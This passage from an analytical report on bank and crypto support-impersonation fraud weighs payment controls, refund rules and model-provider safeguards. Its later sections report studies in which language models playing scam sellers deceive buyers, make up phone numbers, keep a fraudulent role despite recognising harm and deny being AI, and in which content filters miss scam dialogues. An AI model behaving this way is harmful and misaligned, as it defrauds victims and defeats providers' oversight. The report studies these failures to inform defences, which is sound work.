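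Criminals could get round this too, by using stolen codes and card details to set up the victim's token on their own phones. The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Major retail banks to introduce Singpass Face Verification* (2024) describes the banks' response, which is to check a face scan against national records before activating a token in higher-risk cases. Passkeys have the same weakness wherever a company lets customers who have lost a device regain access with a texted code.

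Phishing cases in Singapore fell by 26.8% in 2025, almost exactly as much as scams overall. Losses to phishing fell by 32.8%, compared with 17.9% for all scams, which is consistent with criminals finding it harder to empty bank accounts. In most of the remaining phishing cases, victims typed in their card details and approved a card payment. The large banks have since phased out texted codes for card payments by customers who have a digital token.

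Passkeys lower s for account takeover, and making scam conversations cheaper hardly weakens them, because a customer can't read out a key they have never seen. They don't help a customer who lets the caller control the computer after logging in, or who authorises a payment to the scammer. In 80.8% of Singapore's scam cases in the first half of 2026, the victims made the payments themselves. That figure covers all scams, including fake online shops, so the share for support impersonation may be lower.

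### What teaching customers achieves

The best experimental hint comes from the 2024 study in which a voice agent phoned people playing company secretaries. In the fake IT support calls, the strongest warning cut the share who revealed a password by 57%. In the hypothetical campaign, a fall that large would make a gang with human callers lose money, while one with voice agents would still make a small profit.

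Teaching people about scams probably helps less in practice, because those volunteers heard the warning shortly before the calls. In a Rush University study that ran a simulated scam on older people, those who were more aware of scams resisted better. But they may also be more careful in other ways, so this doesn't show that a lesson would have the same effect.

Singapore spends heavily on public education about scams and measures it mostly by reach. Nearly seven in ten people surveyed had seen its main campaign, and 82% said it motivated them to protect themselves. Between March and August 2026, volunteers could receive automated calls that imitated scammers posing as officials. In October, a government technology team invited residents to try a "Scam Vaccine" made up of realistic AI scam simulations, according to *‘Scam vaccines’ built by GovTech unit aims to help Singapore residents* (Koh,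 2026).

The vaccine encourages people to question the scammer's logic, which may be the wrong habit to practise. A customer who argues stays on the line, and the criminal can prepare an answer to every objection. Practising hanging up and opening the app would directly train people to check the contact through a separate channel.

These exercises could settle the question. The organisers could give the training to a random half of the people who sign up, then have a voice agent phone both groups a few months later with a harmless imitation of a support scam. At 50 cents a call, phoning 10,000 people would cost about $5,000, so the low price of automated calls helps defenders as well as criminals.

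### Why a seed phrase needs no check

Self-custody wallets allow a simpler defence than bank accounts do, because owners can treat any request for their seed phrase as fraud. A wallet maker's support staff never need the phrase, since it would not help them fix anything the owner can't fix alone. A bank has good reasons to ask customers questions, so its customers have to tell real requests from false ones.

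The rule can therefore be that nobody who asks for the phrase gets it, even if they really work for the company. The owner then doesn't need to verify who is asking. In the earlier calculation, the request itself is the evidence of fraud, because no honest agent would make it.

The rule also has to cover seed phrases that customers receive from someone else. Coinbase warns that it will never call or text a customer with a new seed phrase or a wallet address to move funds to. In some of the New York thefts, the thieves allegedly had victims move funds to a wallet whose seed phrase the thieves already held. A customer could have fallen for this while following the rule "never tell anyone your seed phrase."

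Tony's case shows another gap. He typed his phrase into a website that looked like Trezor's rather than telling it to the caller, and owners do sometimes have to enter the phrase to restore a wallet. A safer wording is that owners should enter the phrase only into the wallet itself, when they have decided to restore it, and never into a website or because of a call or message.

When people follow this rule, s falls to zero for thefts that depend on the seed phrase, whether the caller is a person or a model. The rule doesn't stop fake helpers on social media who charge a fee to "recover" a wallet, or callers who persuade the owner to send the coins to a "safe" address. Because of those callers, Coinbase's rule against moving funds at anyone's request matters as much to wallet owners as to the exchange's own customers.

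## Holding, blocking and refunding payments

An in-app check helps only the customers who use it, and a passkey doesn't stop a payment that its owner approves. Banks and exchanges can still act when the money moves. Controls on the payment itself work the same way whether a person or a language model persuaded the victim. They can stop a victim from paying (s), reduce what each victim loses (V) or reduce what the criminal keeps (k). The yield per conversation is s × V × k.

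### Withdrawal delays and approved addresses

A withdrawal delay makes a customer wait before money can leave the account. Support impersonators depend on urgency, and a day's wait gives the customer time to mention the problem to a relative or phone the real company.

All the South Korean crypto exchanges that trade in won have agreed to delay withdrawals, according to Jin's *All KRW Virtual Asset Exchanges Implement 'Withdrawal Delay System' Starting Today*. After a customer's first deposit, the exchange blocks all crypto withdrawals for 72 hours. After each later deposit, it blocks withdrawals of crypto worth the deposited amount for 24 hours. The delays are meant to stop gangs from turning money stolen from bank customers into crypto and sending it abroad before anyone notices.

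These rules do little to protect the customers whom fake exchange staff most want to reach. The holding period starts with a deposit, so someone who bought coins two years ago can immediately send all of them to a thief. Exempting long-standing customers would leave the same gap, because they tend to have large balances.

Some exchanges also suspended the delay for a time, and a gang could choose one of those exchanges. In May 2025 the Financial Supervisory Service, a Korean regulator, announced that it would strengthen the delay system, and three exchanges prepared to restore delays they had suspended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System*. The regulator evidently thought the suspension did harm. A comparison of the amount of stolen money at the three exchanges, before and during the suspension, with the amount at exchanges that kept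 the delay would give better evidence.

A payment delay does not stop the fraud if the caller coaches the victim to wait. The caller can describe the delay as normal and phone again the next day. Only the few people who have already agreed to pay need a second call, so these calls cost little even for a human crew.

An approved-address list is stricter because the exchange sends coins only to addresses that the customer registered earlier. A new address becomes usable after a wait, typically a day or two. This works well against account takeover, because a thief who logs in can send coins only to the owner's own wallets. In an authorised payment, the victim can add the thief's address, so the list only delays the theft. After the 2025 data theft, Coinbase advised customers to turn its list on, but the people who follow such advice are probably the careful ones. Making the list the default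 would protect the others too.

These controls delay honest customers. A trader may miss a good price, and a customer who fears an exchange is about to fail has good reason to want the coins out immediately, as FTX customers did in November 2022.

Banks can reduce this cost by holding only suspicious payments. Since 30 October 2024, British banks have been allowed to hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have grounds to suspect fraud. Choosing the right payments is hard because so few are fraudulent. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) puts scams at £116 of every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's instant transfer system. (APP stands for authorised push payment, the British term for a bank transfer that the payer authorises.) Suppose a bank holds the 1% of payments, by value, that look most suspicious, and that these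 include 70% of the scams. Of every £10,000 it holds, £81 is fraudulent, so it delays about £122 of honest payments for each £1 of fraud.

### Limits on amounts and on crypto cash machines

A limit on new recipients caps what a customer can send to an unfamiliar account or address on the first day. It lowers V, especially for rich targets. At the average Brooklyn loss of $160,000, a $1,000 limit would cut the yield per conversation from about $960 to $6, unless the thief came back. At $1,000 a day, he would need 160 days to take the full amount, and the victim would have to believe him throughout.

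A fraudster can coach a victim to ask the company to raise the limit, so increases should take effect only after a wait. The wait inconveniences people who are buying a car or paying a deposit on a home, but they usually know about the payment some days ahead.

Crypto cash machines are a way around limits at banks and exchanges. The customer feeds in banknotes, and the machine sends crypto to whatever address the customer scans. The bank sees only a cash withdrawal. The FBI received almost 11,000 complaints involving these machines in 2024, with losses of about $247 million, an average of roughly $22,500 per complaint.

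Since 2024, California has limited each customer to $1,000 a day with any one cryptocurrency machine operator. A Minnesota law from the same year capped new customers at $2,000 a day and required operators to refund new customers who reported a fraud within 14 days. A coached victim can get around these caps by going to another operator's machine, because each company knows only its own customers. The caps do little harm to honest users, because anyone with a bank account can buy larger amounts on an exchange, usually for a much lower fee.

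### Warnings, name checks and wallet screening

A payment warning appears just before the customer confirms a transfer. Simple warnings show everyone the same text, while better ones ask what the payment is for and describe the scam that fits the answer. Frontier Economics found that some British firms had moved from basing warnings only on the amount to also using the type of scam and the customer's risk. In the most suspicious cases, specialist staff talk to the customer, which one firm called "breaking the spell".

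The caller can explain away a warning before the victim sees it. If the caller has told the victim to give a false reason for the payment, the app will warn about the wrong scam. Warnings delay each customer by only a few seconds, but people who see many of them learn to tap past them.

Bank branch staff are harder for fraudsters to prepare for. Under the Banking Protocol, British branch staff look for signs that a customer is being defrauded and call the police. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, reports 12,034 emergency calls under the scheme in 2025 and £58.8 million kept from criminals, or about £4,900 a call. In one case, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 came back to the branch for another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside. Some customers the staff stopped may have paid later by another route, so the £58.8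 million is probably somewhat too high. The scheme also reaches few victims, since only 1% of British scam payments go through a branch.

Banks can also use Confirmation of Payee, a British service that compares the name the customer typed with the name on the receiving account. It shows a mismatch if the "safe account" belongs to a stranger whom the gang has paid for its use, although a trusting customer may accept the gang's excuse for the mismatch.

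A crypto address has no name attached, so exchanges screen it by its history. Before releasing coins, the exchange looks up the recipient's address in a tracing company's database and blocks the transfer if the address is linked to earlier thefts. But a thief can create a new address with no history for every victim, at no cost. An exchange could hold large transfers to unused addresses, but this would also delay honest customers who have just set up a self-custody wallet.

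The receiving bank can look for fraud without relying on the victim, because an account that suddenly takes in large sums from strangers and passes them on within minutes looks the same whatever the victims believe. Frontier Economics reports that most of the firms it studied had strengthened this kind of monitoring since 2023.

### Freezing and recovering the money

Once a payment has gone through, only a freeze can stop the criminal from keeping it. An FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 cases in 2025. Thieves had tried to take $1.16 billion in those cases, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%.

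This rate covers cases that reached the team in time and with enough detail to act on. The average sum at stake was almost $300,000. The $679 million is about 3% of all the losses reported to the bureau that year. The team used to deal mainly with businesses tricked into paying false invoices, but saw a rise in tech support and account takeover cases in 2025. It handled 360 such cases among people over 60, who sent the bureau more than 21,000 complaints about support fraud, so fewer than 2% of those victims could have benefited. Account takeovers are also hard to pursue, because one theft can involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different banks.

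Victims don't report the fraud while they still believe the caller, so coaching delays the report and prevents recovery of the money. Freezing accounts can also hurt honest people. Someone who sells a used car to a buyer paying with stolen money may have their account blocked.

South Korea has a procedure that returns frozen money to victims without a lawsuit. Chakwon's *Crypto Voice Phishing Recovery in Korea* (2026) explains that victims had been unable to use it once thieves converted the money to crypto. A law that took effect on 1 October 2026 extends the procedure to crypto. The Financial Services Commission's *Revised Rules on Telecom-based Financial Fraud to Bolster Response against Vishing Scams* (2026) lists the exchanges' new duties, which banks already have: asking customers why they are making a transaction, watching for suspicious transactions, freezing accounts and helping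 with refunds.

Under the draft in the Financial Services Commission's *Rules Change Proposed to Enable Loss Refund from Voice Phishing Scams* (2026), victims who lost coins would receive the same number of the same coins, even if the price has changed. Victims who lost Korean won that the thief converted into coins would also receive coins, so they would take the risk that the price has fallen. Victims without a crypto account could have an approved company sell the coins for them.

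Speed matters most in such a system. Since August 2026, Korean banks, phone companies and investigators have been able to pool data on suspected scam calls more easily (Financial Services Commission, *Anti-Vishing Information Sharing via ASAP Available for Financial, Telecom and Investigation Data*, 2026). According to UK Finance, British mobile networks send banks a similar signal in real time.

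The FBI has also tried to reach victims before they finish paying. Operation Level Up, which began in January 2024, identifies people who are sending money to fake crypto investment platforms and warns them. The bureau says it has warned more than 8,000 people and saved them over $500 million. In 2025 it warned 3,780 people, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. It estimated that year's savings at $226 million, or about $60,000 per person, which depends on a guess about how much more each person would have paid.

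These results concern investment fraud, which lasts for weeks or months. A support scam can be over long before an agent could call. The closest equivalent would be warning people whose details have just leaked, before the gang reaches them.

### Refunds as an incentive for banks

Making banks refund victims gives the banks a financial reason to stop fraudulent payments. The refund itself doesn't take money from the criminal, and Frontier Economics found that British banks recovered only 16% of the money in refundable scam claims.

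Suppose a fraud detection system costs a bank £1 million a year and prevents £1.5 million of scam payments. A bank that refunds every victim saves £1.5 million and has a clear reason to buy the system, while a bank that refunds nobody gains only some goodwill. If the sending and receiving banks each pay half of every refund, the sending bank saves only £750,000 and may not buy the system, even though it prevents more fraud than it costs. But splitting refunds also gives the receiving bank a reason to look for criminals among its own customers.

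The UK chose the equal split. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required payment firms to refund victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days. Firms may deduct up to £100, and they can refuse a claim if the customer ignored warnings or was otherwise very careless, unless the customer was vulnerable in a way that affected their judgement. According to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*, the regulator lowered the cap from a planned £415,000 after industry objections.

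The rule covers only transfers between UK accounts. It excludes card payments, foreign transfers, payments to crypto exchanges and, in most cases, payments between two accounts belonging to the same person. If a fake security officer persuades a bank customer to buy crypto and send it on, the customer may therefore have no right to a refund.

In the rule's first 18 months, firms refunded 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, or £316 million (PSR (2026)). Frontier Economics estimates that the refunded share rose from 54% to 65% when claims outside the rule are also counted.

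### Bank impersonation before and after the rule

UK Finance publishes separate figures for criminals who pose as the victim's bank or the police and persuade the victim to make a payment.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 21,177 | 29,406 | 16,948 | 10,594 | 7,789 | 6,016 |
| Losses | £90.9m | £137.3m | £109.8m | £78.9m | £67.9m | £55.5m |
| Loss per case | £4,300 | £4,700 | £6,500 | £7,400 | £8,700 | £9,200 |
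| Share returned to victims | 57% | 58% | 75% | 78% | 70% | 80% |

Losses halved between 2021 and 2024, but the compulsory refund rule applied only in the last three months of that period. They fell another 18% in 2025, slightly less than the earlier average of 21% a year. The table therefore gives little reason to credit the rule with the decline. Refunds may still have contributed, because most large banks were already refunding many victims under a voluntary code. UK Finance credits advertising and payment warnings, but gives no comparison that could separate their effect from that of everything else banks did.

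Criminals were stealing from fewer people and taking more from each. Cheap automated calls should lead them to steal from more people and take less from each. UK account takeover figures fit that prediction better, as criminals who logged in to bank accounts made 11% more thefts in 2025 but took 27% less money. Banks must normally refund these thefts, so they have long had reason to limit them, and the smaller losses per case may show that their controls work.

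The fall in bank impersonation may have stopped. Lloyds' *The seven words that reveal you're talking to a scammer* reports that cases of bank and police impersonation among its customers were 18% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Over the full year, cases involving fake broadband and mobile companies rose 57%. These figures come from one bank, but Lloyds is among the largest in the country.

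An evaluation by Frontier Economics for the regulator found that losses across all types of authorised payment fraud were 21% lower in the first year of the refund rule than in April to December 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. It used data from firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments. It counted scams by payment date, included only those that victims reported within six months, and adjusted for the summer peak.

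No firm was exempt from the rule, so the study had no control group. Its best evidence is that the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The five that had received the most stolen money, relative to their size, cut it by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some not at all. I discount this a little, because firms with unusually high fraud in one period tend to have less in the next. The power to hold suspicious payments also took effect in the same month as the rule. But firms described the refunds as a reason for buying new systems, and one said its losses were about half what it had forecast.

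Some of the fraud probably moved to foreign transfers and crypto exchanges. Between 2023 and 2025, losses on foreign transfers rose from £21 million to £60 million, and losses on payments to crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million. Crypto fraud was already growing, so the rule can't have caused all of the increase. Frontier Economics estimates that firms spent £44 million to £56 million a year on complying with the rule and preventing fraud, which leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. If the rule caused the whole rise in losses on foreign transfers, and if scams that take longer to report fell as much as the others, the net result is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million.

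The banks dispute this. UK Finance, their trade body, reports that authorised payment fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576 million, and says that refunds are "not stopping fraud". It counts cases by the date the bank closed the claim, so its figures include investment scams that began long before the rule. Victims of bank impersonation usually notice quickly, so the two ways of counting should give much closer results for that type of fraud.

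### Whether refunds make customers careless

The main objection to refunds is moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else covers the losses. A customer who expects a refund may ignore a warning, and a dishonest one may falsely claim to have been scammed.

The British data show little sign of either. Firms rejected 3% of claims over 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. Frontier Economics found that firms rejected 0.5% of claims, by value, because the customer had made up the fraud.

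These measurements are weak because they count only what firms could prove. Several firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to apply even when they think a customer was careless. One firm rejected more than a quarter of its claims on this ground, while others rejected none. A few firms suspected that false claims had increased but could not show it.

A better reason to doubt the objection is that most people don't know about the rule. In a January 2025 survey, only 24% had heard of it, and around half of the victims who got no refund had never asked for one (PSR). People can't become careless because of a protection they don't know exists. This argument will weaken if awareness grows, as the regulator hopes. It would then be useful to compare how often customers abandon a payment after a warning at firms that advertise refunds and at firms that don't.

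Much of the harm remains after a refund. The victim has still been deceived and frightened, and may have waited days for the money. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of victims described long-term effects.

The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation in December 2026 on changes to the rule and a decision in May 2027. It includes guidance on how much care customers must take and on transfers between a person's own accounts, which put many crypto thefts outside the rule.

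### Refund rules in the EU and the United States

The UK is still the only country that makes firms refund authorised payment fraud in general, as Seers reported for Reuters in 2026. EU negotiators agreed on a narrower rule in November 2025. If a criminal poses as the customer's own payment firm and tricks the customer into approving a payment, the firm must refund it, provided the customer tells both the firm and the police. This covers the bank version of support impersonation almost exactly, but not impersonation of software companies or wallet makers. The rule takes effect only after a transition period, so EU banks don't yet have to make these refunds.

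In the United States, a fraud victim's right to a refund depends on who moved the money. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, banks generally have to refund most of what a thief takes by logging in, even if the thief tricked the customer into revealing a code. The act doesn't cover payments that customers were tricked into making themselves, and it mostly excludes bank wires. In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the act to crypto accounts, but it withdrew the proposal four months later.

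Coinbase voluntarily promised to refund customers who had sent crypto to the thieves as a direct result of its data theft, up to the day it disclosed the breach, once it had checked each claim. The expected cost of up to $400 million was a strong reason to protect customer records better, but the promise covered only that incident. An exchange with a standing duty to refund would know in advance that each future theft will cost it money, and could weigh that against the drawbacks of making customers wait for large withdrawals.

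### What a halved yield does to the fraud

Suppose these controls together halve the yield per conversation in the invented campaign, from $12 to $6. The 500 conversations then bring in $3,000.

| | Human callers | Voice agent, ten-minute calls |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of contacts and conversations | $4,500 | $2,250 |
| Profit at a yield of $12 | $1,500 | $3,750 |
| Profit at a yield of $6 | −$1,500 | $750 |

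The gang with human callers has to stop or find richer victims. The gang with a voice agent still earns a fifth of what it did, and it can repeat the campaign with little extra work. A $1,000 limit on each loss has these effects because it halves the average loss of $2,000.

The automated campaign loses money only if the yield drops below its break-even point of $4.50, and few measures can lower it that far alone. But the effects of measures that act on different parts of the yield multiply. If warnings stop 30% of the people who would have paid, limits reduce the average loss by 30% and faster freezes reduce the criminal's share by 30%, the yield falls to $4.12 and the campaign loses about $190. With cuts of 25% each, it still makes about $280. Several moderate controls can therefore make the campaign unprofitable together, as long as they don't all stop the same victims.

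Rich customers remain profitable targets for fraudsters even if warnings stop most of those who would have paid. A limit on the amount they can send protects them better, because it reduces a $160,000 theft and a $2,000 theft to the same size. For large balances, I would put strict limits and long delays first, and let customers loosen them only slowly.

### Why self-custody escapes most of these controls

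Every control described so far needs a company between the victim and the thief. A thief who has the seed phrase of a self-custody wallet can move the funds directly on the network, so there is no company to delay or limit the transfer or to refund the victim. Some wallet apps warn their users about known scam addresses, but the thief can use a different app.

Stolen coins can still later reach a company that can freeze them, such as an exchange. Issuers of some dollar-linked coins can also freeze them at any address, but Bitcoin has no issuer, and a thief can swap freezable coins for others within minutes. Korea's new law helps with stolen coins only if they reach an exchange it covers.

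Thieves often persuade victims to move coins from an exchange account to a "safe" wallet. The withdrawal is then the last point at which a company can intervene. An exchange that delays large first transfers to a new address protects its customers from this theft, but annoys those who really are moving to self-custody.

People who hold their own keys can add a similar obstacle with a multi-signature wallet, which moves coins only when enough keys sign, for example two of three. If the owner keeps the keys in different places or gives one to a relative, typing one seed phrase into a fake website doesn't empty the wallet. A caller could try to talk the owner into using a second key, but the owner would have to fetch it or explain the emergency to someone else. This kind of wallet is more complicated, and an owner who loses two of the three keys loses the coins.

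## Refusals and monitoring by model providers

A thief who empties a self-custody wallet may never deal with a bank or an exchange. But a thief who uses a language model to talk to the victim may depend on a company, because most people use capable models through the servers of the firm that runs them. That firm can train the model to refuse fraudulent work, look for fraud among its customers, and close the accounts of those who commit it.

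Refusals and monitoring mainly raise h, the cost of a conversation in the profit equation. If every provider refused to serve the operator in the invented campaign, he would have to replace his 50-cent calls with $5 calls made by people, and his profit would fall from $3,750 to $1,500. Refusals can therefore cost him at most $2,250, and only if he can't find another model.

### Refusing advice and refusing work

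A model can advise a fraudster on a scam or do part of the work for him. The fullest test of the advice is *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government body. The researchers chose three frauds with the help of police and policy officials: romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, in which a criminal poses as an executive and tells an employee to send money. They split each fraud into six stages, from planning to reaching more victims, and wrote an opening question and a follow-up for each stage. The twelve prompts for each fraud had two versions, one that stated the criminal purpose and one that hid it.

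The team put these conversations to 14 models and collected 20,088 responses. Another language model graded each response from 1 (a refusal) to 6 on how ready it was for use in a fraud. On this scale, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, meaning the model refused or gave only generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning a criminal could have used the material immediately. On a separate scale for information, 67.5% of responses offered no more than experts would expect from a basic web search.

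Safety training explains much of this. Developers had altered two of the models to remove it, and 22.5% of those models' responses scored 4 or more. Hiding the criminal purpose also raised the average score, but by only 0.86 points.

The test may understate what a persistent criminal could get. The prompts were fixed, so the team could not follow up on a half-useful answer, and it did not try the most sophisticated attacks on the safeguards. The newest models it tested date from 2025. The team also relied on experts' judgement of what a web search would find, instead of comparing the answers with real searches.

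Of the three frauds, CEO impersonation is the most similar to support impersonation, and the models helped with it most. When the prompts were openly criminal, its average score was 1.62, compared with 1.17 for identity theft, which involved more technical requests. Mai and colleagues suggest that legitimate and harmful requests are harder to tell apart when they involve persuading people.

Support impersonators have little need for a model's advice, because they can buy copies of bank websites and the ATHR platform comes with a ten-part call script. A model saves them money by talking to victims, so whether it will do that matters more than whether it will give advice.

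### Ten models in the role of a fraudulent seller

Squire, of the security company F-Secure, tested this with a small scam that is common on marketplace websites. The seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance or $35 now and $35 on arrival, and never delivers it. The instructions to the model described the listing and payment terms in plain language, without using the word "scam" or trying to get around safeguards.

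Each of ten current models played the seller 30 times against each of four buyers, ranging from trusting to guarded. The same model also played the buyer. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%).

| Model | Refused or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance | Seller accepted payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
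| Opus | 7 | 25 | 88 | 0 |
| Muse | 55 | 58 | 1 | 6 |
| Sonnet | 0 | 78 | 41 | 1 |
| Qwen | 0 | 89 | 12 | 19 |
| GPT | 0 | 90 | 29 | 1 |
| Nemotron | 0 | 92 | 1 | 27 |
| Kimi | 13 | 99 | 4 | 4 |
| GLM | 0 | 102 | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 104 | 2 | 13 |
| All | 196 | 737 | 188 | 79 |

Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Buyers who paid usually did so by the third turn.

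Counting only refusals would miss much of what protected the buyers. Grok refused all 120 times, 110 of them in its first message, but it addressed its refusals to whoever had set the task, so a real buyer would have learned nothing from them. Muse stopped playing its role in 59 conversations to give the buyer safety advice, but in four of these it went back to selling in its next message, and three of those buyers paid.

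Opus usually stayed in the conversation and offered honest terms, with payment when the furniture arrived. In half of those cases it said openly that it was abandoning the script. Sonnet and GPT also accepted payment on delivery, but mostly when the guarded buyer insisted, and they took money in advance from nearly all the more trusting buyers. The remaining five models showed little or no safety behaviour.

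Protection that depends on the victim's resistance would do little in a support scam, because the caller's story is designed to frighten the customer out of resisting. A fake security officer also can't fall back on an honest arrangement like payment on delivery, because an honest caller would have to tell the customer that nothing is wrong and hang up.

The guarded buyer wanted some sign that the seller was a real person who could be found again, and paid in only 21% of the conversations in which the seller complied with its instructions. Kimi got past this buyer most often. It made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. DeepSeek did so in eight conversations, and the buyer paid in all eight. The instructions contained no phone number, so the models made up these details during the conversation, while a human caller would have to prepare or improvise them.

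In 472 conversations, the seller's private reasoning or its messages treated the exchange as a possible scam. The buyer still paid in 133 of them, and Sonnet accounted for 65 of those. In one case, it reasoned that the arrangement looked legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although there was no furniture. Squire thinks the models assessed their own honesty instead of the buyer's risk. The 133 is a minimum because OpenAI encrypts GPT's reasoning, so nobody could check it for the same suspicion.

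Both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost about $18 in total, or 2.5 cents per payment. For four of the models, each payment cost under half a cent. Real customers pay far less often than these buyers did. If only one engaged person in 100 paid, as in the invented campaign, conversations at 1.5 cents each would still cost $1.50 per payer.

The 61% is a poor estimate of s, the share of engaged people who pay. The buyers were language models playing people who wanted the furniture, and their instructions mentioned a simulation. Because one model played both parts, a high score could reflect a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. Squire tested one scam, in English text, with at most $70 at stake, and a model might refuse more often when the sums are larger. Some models also suspected a test, which may have made them look safer than they are.

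### Why a fake support agent is hard to refuse

A company that sets up an AI support agent writes instructions that give the agent a name and role, explain how to check a customer's identity, and list the tools it can use. A criminal who imitates that company can write nearly the same text. The main difference is that he doesn't work for the company, which the model can't detect.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a fraud that the company stopped that year, in which a Chinese app studio used Claude to play the members of more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April, the studio used over 4,700 invented members to talk to at least 25,000 real people. Its instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in role in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. No single conversation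 showed that users were buying credits to write to people who did not exist. In a few cases Claude's reasoning identified harm, but its reply stayed in character, much as in Squire's 133 conversations.

Models will also hide that they are machines. Gressel and colleagues instructed three models from 2024 and 2025 to pose as a person, then asked each one in five different ways whether it was an AI, repeating each question 20 times. The models never disclosed that they were AI in any of the 300 answers.

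If a provider refused anything that resembles support fraud, most of the refusals would affect honest companies. Suppose one in 10,000 support agents on a platform is fraudulent, and a test catches 90% of the fraudulent agents but wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. The provider would then block about 110 honest agents for each fraudulent one. These rates are invented, but banks face the same problem when they choose which payments to hold.

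Requests with no legitimate use are easier to refuse. If a model refused to generate messages that ask for a seed phrase or tell a customer to move savings to a "safe" account, almost no legitimate users would be inconvenienced. Requests for one-time codes are harder, because some banks do ask callers for them.

### What content filters catch

Providers can also run a filter, a separate program that reads the conversation and flags harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers commonly use: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had a model write 250 romance-scam dialogues, each covering seven days of the trust-building stage, and counted a dialogue as flagged if any message triggered the filter.

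No filter correctly detected any of the dialogues. OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of them, but every flag was a mistake. For example, it misclassified a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

This result transfers poorly to support impersonation. The romance dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money, so they contained little besides friendly talk. A support scammer makes the threat and the request in a single conversation, often within minutes. Gressel and colleagues also tested the filters on fake tax demands, which are short and threatening and so closer to support scams. Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of those, and 75.6% of dialogues in which a buyer pretends to have overpaid and asks for the difference back. The other two filters flagged none, probably because Google and OpenAI built them to find abusive language.

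The 97.6% figure is probably too high for support fraud, because a model wrote the tax dialogues to be urgent and threatening, while a good support impersonator sounds calm and helpful. The filter flagged only 0.4% of the control group, but that group consisted of ordinary chats. A better control would be recordings of real bank staff warning customers about suspicious payments, which use much of the same vocabulary. Without that comparison, the number of honest calls the filter would stop is unknown.

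These filters are tools for developers to add to their own products, and a criminal has no reason to add one. They would affect fraud only if the model provider applied them to all its customers.

### What providers see across accounts

A provider has information that no single conversation contains. In the dating case, one studio ran thousands of invented people at once and sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks, up to 94 per recipient. Its backend tracked which users had begun to suspect a bot. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people whom the studio paid to make video calls and follow users on social media, which Claude could not do.

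Anthropic banned the accounts, but the studio got much of its access through resellers and used throwaway accounts, so it probably expected to lose some. Other companies' models wrote suggested replies for the paid workers and made the profile pictures, so each provider saw only part of the business. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also describes this problem. Anthropic shared its findings with the other labs and with Apple and Google, which run the app stores.

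OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company investigated a network in Cambodia after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned it. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams. It also posed as law enforcement agencies and told people to pay fines for serious crimes, which is the closest these cases come to support impersonation. Workers used ChatGPT to write and translate messages and to forge documents. The network may have reached hundreds of people. Its members wrote of victims who lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not confirm those losses.

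OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports bans on networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT for scripts, impersonation and translation. By February 2026, one group running a fake dating agency for young men in Indonesia was combining manual prompting with an automated chatbot, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026).

Google has sued scammers as well as closing accounts. *Google Is Suing Chinese Scammers Who Are Using Gemini* (Schneier, 2026) describes a group called Outsider Enterprise, which sold scam kits with nearly 300 templates through Telegram. The group allegedly taught its customers to use Google's Gemini model to copy websites, including those of Google and the road toll system E-ZPass. Google also worked with AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile to block the group's texts. Schneier, a security expert, supported the lawsuit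 but was not sure it would have any effect.

None of these reports shows how much income the criminals lost. Anthropic (2026) banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, but that number covers every breach of its rules, including use from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. OpenAI has estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. The estimate can include only the scams that OpenAI recognised.

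A more useful number would be how many conversations a criminal holds before the provider bans him. Suppose a new account costs him $34, the average cost of getting past an exchange's identity check with an AI-made fake. The invented campaign needs 500 conversations. If the provider closes each account after 50 conversations, he needs ten accounts, which cost $340 of his $3,750 profit. If it closes them after five, he needs 100 accounts and keeps only $350. Where the provider doesn't check identity, a new account costs close to nothing, so even quick bans barely reduce his profit.

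### Checks on voice and phone customers

Phone companies are better placed than model providers to catch the fraud early. In the invented campaign, the criminal makes 20 contacts for each person who engages, so the phone company sees 20 times as many events as the model provider. At $34 per replacement account, he makes no profit if the phone company spots him within about 90 calls, or if the model provider spots him within four or five conversations.

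Gangs already buy from ordinary suppliers. The Mexican CallFlow system, for example, relied on three commercial models, so up to three companies could have checked who their customer was.

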